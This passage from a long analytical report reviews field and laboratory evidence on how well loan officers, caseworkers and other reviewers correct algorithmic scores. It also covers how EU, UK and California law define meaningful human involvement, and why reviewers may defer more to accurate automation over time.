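A lender could find out more by lending to a random sample of the people its officers want to refuse, but this costs money. A cheaper method is to assign applicants to officers at random and compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose a strict officer lends to 60 out of 100 applicants and three default, while a lenient one lends to 70 out of 100 and six default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, the ten extra loans led to three extra defaults. That is a 30% default rate, so the strict officer was right to refuse that group.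 This method gives a default rate only for the group and cannot show which of the ten would have repaid.

Refusals also raise concerns about discrimination. Longhofer's *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides* describes a common worry that overrides let prejudice back into decisions that a score would have made uniformly. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared US mortgage lenders' decisions with recommendations from government software that does not consider race. The software recommended approval less often for minority applicants, and observable risk factors such as credit scores and debt explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. Biased overrides can therefore explain only a limited part of the gap, although the risk factors may themselves reflect earlier discrimination.

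### Suppliers who could adjust the recommended credit

There is little field evidence on whether credit officers improve on a credit model, and the available studies measure different things. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. The company Credit2B used a neural network to predict which customers would pay on time, and recommended a credit limit for each. Most suppliers used the recommendation in their loan paperwork, and many limited how far staff could depart from it.

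At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider on Credit2B's website that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. Before the slider, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. This difference then grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total.

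Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Their loans also became less likely to end up with a debt collector. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. A supplier might well have information about these companies that was missing from the model. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed customers or for private ones on social media.

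When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. But their total orders grew by 68% more, so they may have knowingly accepted some late payments to win business. If so, a late payment does not show that an override was a mistake, because the suppliers' goal was different from the one the software was designed for.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that discretion can improve lending decisions. However, the study compares more discretion with less, because suppliers without the slider could also depart somewhat from the model. It measures payments that were a few weeks late, not final losses, and the researchers had to guess that a supplier had refused credit when a customer disappeared from its records. They also did not register the subgroups in advance. The result depends on private information, which many credit officers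 do not have. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the information the AI had, and they chose borrowers who repaid less than those it recommended.

### Officers who overruled an AI's refusals

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies overrides at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. A randomly assigned loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them.

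| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more on average, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The average gain is also uncertain, because nobody knows what the AI's decisions would have earned. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn less money under the AI's lower limits and defaulted just as often. For applicants the AI would have refused, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average interest rate. When nearly every loan makes a profit, assumptions like these favour whoever lends more, and they don't count the benefit of the AI avoiding a borrower who later defaults.

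Very few borrowers failed to repay the principal, so the study could not test whether officers reduced defaults. The AI had advised against most of the loans, so the high repayment rate suggests that it was too cautious about the people the officers picked. But the company collects debts aggressively, for example by contacting borrowers' relatives, so repayment does not show that a borrower could comfortably afford the loan.

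The override rate is also unknown. Because of privacy law, the company keeps no information on rejected applicants. The officers overrode about 11,300 of the AI's refusals, but there is no record of how many they confirmed. The company says they rarely refused anyone the AI had approved. The study therefore examines overrides that granted credit, and it cannot show how many good applicants both the AI and the officer turned away.

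The study is more informative about when officers do well. Their contribution to profit, as a share of the amount lent, was about 0.5 percentage points higher when their notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help with repayment. It was about 1 point lower when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, 0.7 points lower when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues, and slightly lower at the busiest times of day. In July 2024, the company began judging officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many defaulted. After that, hometown ties reduced officers' contribution less, but falling behind colleagues reduced it more. Better information and the authority to use it therefore did not ensure good decisions, because officers also responded to personal ties and targets.

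Officers may also make better decisions when they can see why the software reached its result. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested this in a field experiment with loan evaluators. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing evaluators the main factors behind a recommendation barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more accurate. They were better at noticing when the factors did not fit together. Most of the benefit came from correcting a small number of wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

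Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, studied interest rates on LendingClub, a US platform that randomly selected some borrowers for human checks. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those checked by a person paid higher rates. The increases predicted who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, but Woo and colleagues used a 2016 funding shock to separate this effect from the reviewers' ability to detect risk, and concluded that the reviewers were mainly detecting extra risk. They also think some of the increases reflected excessive caution. The study shows that reviewers can add information to a model's estimate, but it covers interest rates, not who gets a loan.

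### When is a credit decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Lenders may still make such decisions if the decisions are necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Lenders that rely on a contract or consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

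The GDPR does not define how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different approach to the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for each applicant. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its weights secret, and argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

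The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to applicants because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In its judgment, the CJEU made no finding of its own about what bank staff do. It based its answer on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, also notes that the Court relied on the German court's description. The Court also did not decide how carefully an officer must review a file. It treated the score as the decision, and because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, the "solely automated" condition was met whether or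 not an officer later signed the refusal.

A lender could point to the share of low-scoring applicants who get a loan as evidence that it does not draw strongly on the score. But this is a kind of override rate, so it would not show whether the officers had read the files. The court did not say whether careful review would make a difference if it nearly always led to the same result.

The judgment comes closest to requiring accuracy where it discusses national laws that authorise automated decisions. Such laws must require measures to minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies, and must provide a right to human intervention. But the duty to minimise and correct errors covers the scoring process as a whole, so a lender would not have to show that the people who intervene catch a particular share of its errors.

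### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee such systems effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The system's provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties for credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

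In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between the duty and the causes of the bias, because the software supplier must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the lender controls their workload, training and incentives, which also affect it. The Act requires lenders to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but not to measure whether those reviewers defer too much to the software.

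A provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should require measures that reduce over-reliance, but they acknowledge that a violation would be hard to prove. Approving one wrong AI output does not show that an officer was biased toward the AI, and the correct decision is often unknown. This is especially difficult in credit, because a wrongly refused applicant has no repayment record on that loan to reveal the mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may encourage reviewers to overcorrect, since the Act mentions the risk of trusting AI too much but not too little.

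Some lending software may fall outside the Act. According to HIIG, most German banks still use fixed if-then rules to assess credit, and the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to such software because the article covers automated processing of any kind.

### The UK and California tests

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The UK restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. A UK lender that doesn't use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, can generally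 automate its credit decisions as long as it tells applicants and lets them contest the result and ask for human intervention.

A UK lender that adds human review must also comply with equality law. Sargeant and colleagues compared hiding uncertain predictions from the officer with showing them with a warning. They argue that hiding them is more likely to be unlawful discrimination, because it would leave some groups without AI-assisted decisions more often than others. Showing a warning is legally safer, but they found no clear evidence that it leads to better decisions.

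California's test is the most specific. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review takes a decision outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the rules apply, the business must notify people in advance and generally let them opt out, though it can sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. Lending counts as a significant decision under the rules, but California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so much ordinary bank lending will fall outside them.

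| Rule | Evidence that would help to show compliance | Must the lender prove that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Records of what officers considered and could change, and of how often low-scoring applicants get loans | No |
| AI Act Article 14 | The provider's instructions and interface design, and the lender's training and staffing records | Not explicitly, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue for measures that work |
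| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Records of what the officer contributed and how far profiling determined the result | No |
| California privacy regulations | Proof that reviewers understood the output, analysed other relevant information and had authority to change the result | No |

These tests can exclude an officer who clicks approve without opening the file, but they don't check whether an officer's overrides are good. The Chinese loan officers would probably have passed even California's test. They had the AI's report, interviewed each applicant, wrote down their reasons and made the final decision. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers still made more than four in ten of the approved loans less profitable.

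## Caseworkers reviewing scores in benefits and public services

Public agencies find it harder than lenders do to judge their reviewers. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but the help an agency gives changes the outcome. If an employment office sends someone on a course and the person finds a job, nobody knows whether they would have found it without the course. An office may also want both to help the people in greatest need and to get as many people as possible into work, so an override that looks like a mistake by one standard can be right by the other.

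### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. A clerk interviewed the person and filled in a questionnaire, and software added up the points. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, analysed the scoring rules after campaigners won access to them in court. Each answer to the 24 questions was worth 0 to 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and one above 59 in the third. People got 7 points for saying the job centre should find them work, and women got 1 point for their sex.

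The profile determined which help a person could apply for. According to HIIG, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the second could apply for most kinds of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could not use the regular programmes. The law allowed special programmes for them, but 38% of local offices did not run any, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016). People in the third profile did get free health insurance without having to look for work, so some may not have wanted a clerk to change the result.

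Clerks could change a profile, but *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) reports that they questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the algorithm's decisions. According to the paper, this was because they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and assumed the process was objective.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. They point to ambiguous rules, electronic monitoring of staff, local managers' interpretations of the policy, working conditions, and differences in how responsible clerks felt for the decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, sorts the reasons into those relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

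Other accounts help explain how such factors could discourage overrides. Policy allowed clerks to change a result only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Panoptykon Foundation. The ministry also kept the scoring criteria from staff, so a clerk who doubted a result could not see which answers had caused it. Many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

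Such a low override rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers lack the power to correct it. If clerks correctly change 50 of 10,000 profiles, they catch 83% of the errors when the software got 60 profiles wrong, but less than 2% when it got 3,000 wrong.

There is little reason to believe that Poland's tool was accurate. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that it relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch, 44% of job centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. But nobody has measured how many people got the wrong profile, so we don't know what share of those errors the clerks caught.

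The official rate also leaves out changes that clerks made less openly. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some clerks worked around the system without formally correcting it, and GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person. They could do this because clerks entered the questionnaire answers. For example, a person might have 62 points, including 7 for saying that the job centre should find them work. If the clerk instead entered that the person has a chance of finding work but needs support, which is worth 0 points, the total would drop to 55. The person would move from the third profile to the second, and the records would show no correction.

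Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the profiles in 2018, and the government abolished the profiles in 2019. Job centres could then offer any unemployed person any form of help, according to gov.pl's *Faster help from the employment office* (2019).

### Swedish caseworkers compared with their algorithm

Sweden's employment service gave its caseworkers more freedom to depart from an algorithm's recommendations, and they did so in 13.5% of cases. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about jobseekers who became unemployed in 2022. The algorithm predicted each person's chance of finding work within six months, then recommended either an independent job search or a programme such as coaching or training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

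Jobseekers booked a time for an online meeting without knowing which caseworker they would meet. The service assigned the meetings more or less at random, so each caseworker saw a similar mix of people on average. Differences between caseworkers' results should therefore come from their decisions, especially since other staff and private companies ran the programmes and monitored the job searches.

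The government had told the service to give priority to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Rambjer measures how well caseworkers did this by how many of the people they left to search alone found full-time work within six months. If many did, the caseworker had kept the programmes for people who needed them more. This comparison is fair only between caseworkers who left the same share of people to search alone, because it is easier to pick a few promising jobseekers than many.

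When a caseworker sent someone to a programme against the algorithm's advice, nobody could observe how that person would have done alone, just as lenders can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. Rambjer used differences between caseworkers to estimate these missing outcomes. For example, among jobseekers with scores above some cut-off, all of whom the algorithm would have had search alone, some caseworkers might let 80% search alone, and 60% of those people find work. Other caseworkers might let 90% search alone, and 58% find work. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate that 56% would have found work if the whole group had searched alone. Rambjer repeated this at many cut-offs to match the share of jobseekers each caseworker let search alone.

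The estimate assumes the line continues in the same way beyond the data. Caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of people to search alone. None left everyone to do so, but the line did not have to extend far to reach that point.

On this measure, caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the algorithm, and only 20% of them beat it. The table compares each way of choosing with a random choice.

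| How people were chosen to search alone | Share who found work, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's original ranking | 2.8 points higher |
| The ranking as the employment service used it | 1.8 points higher |
| Caseworkers' decisions | 0.5 points higher |

According to one sentence in the paper, the caseworkers were 0.5 points less accurate than a random choice, but the paper's table and other figures imply that they were more accurate. The first two rows differ because the employment service applied stricter cut-offs to people who had been unemployed longer. This moved programme places away from the newly unemployed, including some at high risk. The service's rule therefore reduced accuracy almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

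Comparing job-finding rates alone would have missed the caseworkers' effect. Of the people they left to search alone, 56.5% found work, compared with an estimated 56.6% under the algorithm. But the caseworkers should have had a higher rate because they were more selective, letting only 87.4% of people search alone, while the algorithm would have let 91%.

#### What happened to employment

Giving programme places to the neediest jobseekers may not get the most people into work. Suppose that one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work without a programme and a 22% chance with one, while another has a 50% chance without it and a 65% chance with it. A caseworker who gave the only place to the second person would do badly on Rambjer's measure of need, because the first needs help more, but would raise expected employment more.

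Rambjer compared caseworkers who often overrode scores with caseworkers who rarely did, looking at employment among all their jobseekers. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 2.4. By twelve months, the estimated loss was about 0.7 points, and the interval included zero. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

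Caseworkers sent more people to programmes than the algorithm would have, and programmes can delay a return to work because participants spend less time applying for jobs. But Rambjer found that most of the loss came from which people they sent rather than how many. The benefits of some programmes may take more than a year to appear, so the study cannot rule out that the caseworkers' choices had better results later.

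#### Why the caseworkers disagreed with the algorithm

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected the algorithm's recommendation of job search assistance, which is coaching from private companies. In 502 cases, they let the person search alone and the reason they recorded was that the person had a good chance of finding work. The share of these people who found work was 6.8 percentage points above the 55.6% Rambjer expected from a random choice. The benchmark is imperfect because the algorithm recommended this kind of help mainly to people who had been unemployed for months. Even so, the caseworkers seem to have had some skill at recognising people who could manage alone.

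Many of the other reasons had nothing to do with predicting who would find work. In 195 cases, the jobseeker had declined to take part, and those people found work 32 points less often than the benchmark. In another 448, the jobseeker was ineligible under the service's rules because they sat on a company's board, and those people found work 17.5 points less often. An override for either reason counts against the caseworker on the measure of need, even though the caseworker was respecting the jobseeker's wishes or following the rules.

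Rambjer concludes that poor prediction is unlikely to explain the whole gap and that caseworkers also had other aims. They may have tried to choose the people who would benefit most from a programme and misjudged who those people were. This is plausible, but reasons were recorded only when caseworkers rejected a recommendation for a programme. They rejected 54% of those recommendations and 9% of the recommendations to search alone. Because recommendations to search alone were far more common, about 11,000 of the roughly 17,500 overrides sent people to programmes with no recorded reason. Rambjer also had to infer many decisions from whether a programme began within three months, so some apparent overrides may have been delays.

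The overrides also narrowed a gap in programme placement between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. By Rambjer's measure, this difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to programmes. Rambjer counts this as fairer, but where caseworkers overrode more often, fewer natives found work, and employment among immigrants did not detectably change.

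The caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm were no more experienced and no better paid than the others, but they overrode it less often.

### Swiss caseworkers who had nothing to override

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, an algorithm's predictions changed what caseworkers did, even though it made no recommendations. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker and estimated how long they would be unemployed. An algorithm also predicted this, and the caseworker saw its prediction for a randomly chosen half of the jobseekers.

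The canton wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment, but the predictions had the opposite effect. Seeing a prediction of 90 days or less of unemployment made caseworkers about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. Seeing a prediction of more than 180 days did not make a second meeting more likely. The predictions did not noticeably change how many people caseworkers sanctioned or sent to programmes, or how many job applications they required.

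The extra meetings seem to have helped. Among people with short predictions, the share who left unemployment for a job within three months rose by about 7 percentage points. The twelve-month estimate was also positive but much less certain. People did not earn detectably less afterwards or return to unemployment detectably more often, so there is no sign that caseworkers pushed them into worse jobs.

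Arni and Körtner attribute the shift to blame avoidance. If someone is still unemployed after a year, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. A prediction gives the supervisor something to compare the result with. A long spell of unemployment looks bad if the algorithm predicted 60 days, but not if it predicted 300. The caseworker therefore has a reason to put more effort into the people who are predicted to find work quickly.

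In a simple version of their model, the supervisor expects the person to find work within the predicted time. If effort is the share by which the caseworker can shorten the expected spell, the least effort that avoids blame is

1 − predicted duration / duration the caseworker expects without extra effort

Suppose a caseworker expects a spell to last 100 days. To match a prediction of 90 days, the caseworker would need to shorten it by 10%, and to match a prediction of 60, by 40%. A prediction of 120 days would require no extra effort. But a caseworker who expects 300 days and sees a prediction of 60 would need to cut the spell by 80%, and may decide it is not worth trying. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the caseworker also expects a short spell.

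The results mostly fit the model. When the caseworker expected 90 days or less of unemployment and the algorithm predicted the same, seeing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. When the algorithm predicted 90 days or less but the caseworker expected between 91 and 180, the chance did not change. The estimated effect rises again, to about 6 points, for people whom the caseworker expected to be unemployed for more than 180 days. The model does not predict this rise, but the estimate is imprecise.

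When caseworkers did not see a prediction, they held no more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly than with others. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that they simply preferred easy cases, but it does not prove that they feared blame. The experiment did not test that directly by varying whether supervisors could see the predictions. The researchers also looked at many outcomes and subgroups, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

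The predictions were very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Caseworkers therefore gave extra attention to people who were hardly more employable than the rest. This makes it more likely that the attention itself helped these people find work, and that the people the canton had wanted to help could have benefited too.

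The Fribourg algorithm gave caseworkers a prediction but no decision to accept or reject, so an audit of overrides would have found nothing. The prediction still affected who got help and, apparently, who found work sooner. Albright's bail judges may have followed lenient recommendations because doing so protected them from blame. In Fribourg, a favourable prediction would have exposed caseworkers to blame, because it left them without an excuse for a bad result.

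### A hotline whose staff noticed wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence about caseworkers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The highest scores require an investigation unless a supervisor approves an override.

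For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff must have had other information that helped them tell right scores from wrong ones, because general distrust of the software would have made them reject both equally often. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records.

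This is evidence of what the first section called sensitivity, and it comes from ordinary work with real consequences. But the staff did not catch every wrong score, and the fault did not affect cases at random. The study also compares decisions with the score the software should have given, which could be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of the hotline's decisions and interviewed staff for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9% under the staff's decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had relied on the algorithm alone. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account.

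Allegheny County never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20% figure describes a hypothetical policy. The smaller gap also doesn't prove that staff investigated the right families. An investigation can protect a child, but it is also a serious intrusion, and nobody can observe what it would have uncovered in a family the county left alone. The Swedish caseworkers also narrowed a gap between groups, but their choices reduced employment, and a similar loss would be harder to detect in Allegheny.

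Still, the study is evidence against the common worry that human discretion will always add prejudice to a neutral score. Decisions based on the score alone would have differed more between the two groups than the staff's decisions did.

### Do officials follow advice that fits a stereotype?

Reviewers could also catch more errors for one group than for another. If software wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and a caseworker clears 60 in the first and 20 in the second, the overall catch rate is 40%. That average doesn't show that wrongly flagged people in the second group are twice as likely to stay flagged.

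*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, they followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied whether the advice matched stereotypes about a teacher's ethnic group. Participants were more likely to follow negative advice when it matched the stereotypes, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This effect was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

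The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in work and training, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

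The Dutch experiments are evidence against a special trust in algorithms, but they do not show that officials check advice carefully or how often they follow bad advice of any kind. If participants accepted half of all bad advice regardless of who gave it, a comparison between an algorithm and an expert would show no difference. The Greek teachers in the grading survey left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had given it.

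### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment benefits system appears to offer a direct comparison between software working alone and software working with people. In October 2013, the state began using software called MiDAS, which checked claims for discrepancies and could determine that a person had committed fraud without any human involvement. People accused of fraud had to repay their benefits and faced penalties of up to four times that amount.

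*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) reports the results of the state's later reviews of its findings. An early review concluded that 93% of 22,427 automated findings were wrong. A larger review then covered findings made with and without human involvement.

| How the state found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
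| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups of cases are not comparable, so the difference between them does not show that human involvement halved the error rate. MiDAS sent people a questionnaire and could find them guilty automatically if they did not answer within ten days. Many never saw it, because it went to an online account they no longer used. The cases that reached staff probably included more people who had replied, which gave staff more information. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at the screen.

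The figures also cover only people the state found guilty, so they don't show how many false accusations staff stopped. Suppose staff received the same mix of cases as MiDAS, with 15 real frauds and 85 false alarms in every 100. If they confirmed every real fraud, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 false alarms, or 86%, for 44% of their findings to be wrong. But if 56 in every 100 of their cases were real frauds, they could have approved every accusation without reading it and had the same error rate.

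## Whether reviewers defer more over time

Most of the studies above covered a short time or averaged reviewers' decisions over a longer period. A school that tests its signoff in the first term also needs to know whether teachers will still catch errors in the third year, when they are used to the software. They may well catch fewer, for at least four reasons.

A teacher who has approved hundreds of accurate marks may become complacent and check less, or may be tired by the sixtieth essay of the evening. Over months, someone who seldom marks an essay from scratch may lose the skill needed to recognise a wrong mark. A head of department who believes a review takes two minutes may assign thirty an hour, which leaves no time for an essay that needs ten minutes.

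Each cause should leave its own pattern in the data.

| Cause | When reviewers should catch fewer errors | What should restore the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | After a long run of correct scores | A conspicuous error by the software |
| Fatigue | Late in each shift | A break |
| Skill loss | After months with little unaided work, even when they work without the software | Practice without the software |
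| Workload targets | From the date of a new target, among new and experienced staff alike | A lower target |

Skill loss should also affect which scores people override. Complacent or hurried reviewers mostly override less often, whether the score is right or wrong, so both the catch rate and the false override rate fall. Reviewers who have lost skill may override as often as before but choose the wrong scores.

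The causes can also reinforce one another. Suppose teachers spend six minutes reviewing each essay at first, but only three after a year of accurate marks from the software. A manager who times them may then set a target of twenty essays an hour. If the software later gets worse, even teachers who notice will no longer have time to check its marks properly.

### Do more accurate machines get less attention?

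The classic experiments on complacency come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

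After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. But people whose only task was watching the system noticed failures very well, however reliable the routine was.

This experiment suggests that people stop watching a machine that never surprises them, and accurate software produces fewer surprises. But it compared steady machines with changeable ones, so it does not directly show that people pay less attention to more accurate machines. The result for people with a single task also limits what the experiment implies for signoff, since a teacher who reads one essay at a time, with nothing else to do, may stay alert. A caseworker who approves scores between phone calls is more like the people who were also flying the plane.

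In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research and concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, affects both experts and novices, and cannot be overcome by simple practice. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will become less complacent with experience.

Other research shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if searching is their only task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

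*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the same pattern among professionals. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

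The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, and the radiologists may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

People who review automated scores are looking for the software's mistakes. As the software improves, its mistakes become rarer, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them, though there will also be fewer to miss.

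Suppose the software gets 10% of scores wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, so 3% of all scores are uncaught errors. If a new version halves the error rate to 5% and the catch rate drops to 50%, uncaught errors fall to 2.5% of scores. They would rise above 3% only if the catch rate fell below 40%. In the mammogram study, radiologists missed two and a half times as large a share of cancers in the clinic, where cancer was about fifty times rarer. An effect of that size would make the signoff less useful without making the final scores worse.

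Reviewers may also be less prone to this effect than radiologists. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that people searching for rare targets mostly keep their ability to recognise them but demand more evidence before reporting one, which is a change in response bias. Several experiments it discusses suggest that feedback drives much of this change, because people who repeatedly learn that no target was present come to expect none. In tests with road hazards and blood cells, the effect appeared only when people got feedback.

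Teachers seldom find out that a mark was wrong, so they may not become much more reluctant to change marks. They might even become more willing to. In some classification tasks without feedback, people counted more borderline cases as targets when real targets became rarer. A teacher who sees few bad marks might similarly start to change marks that are merely debatable, which would raise the false override rate.

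### Recruiters who knew how accurate their AI was

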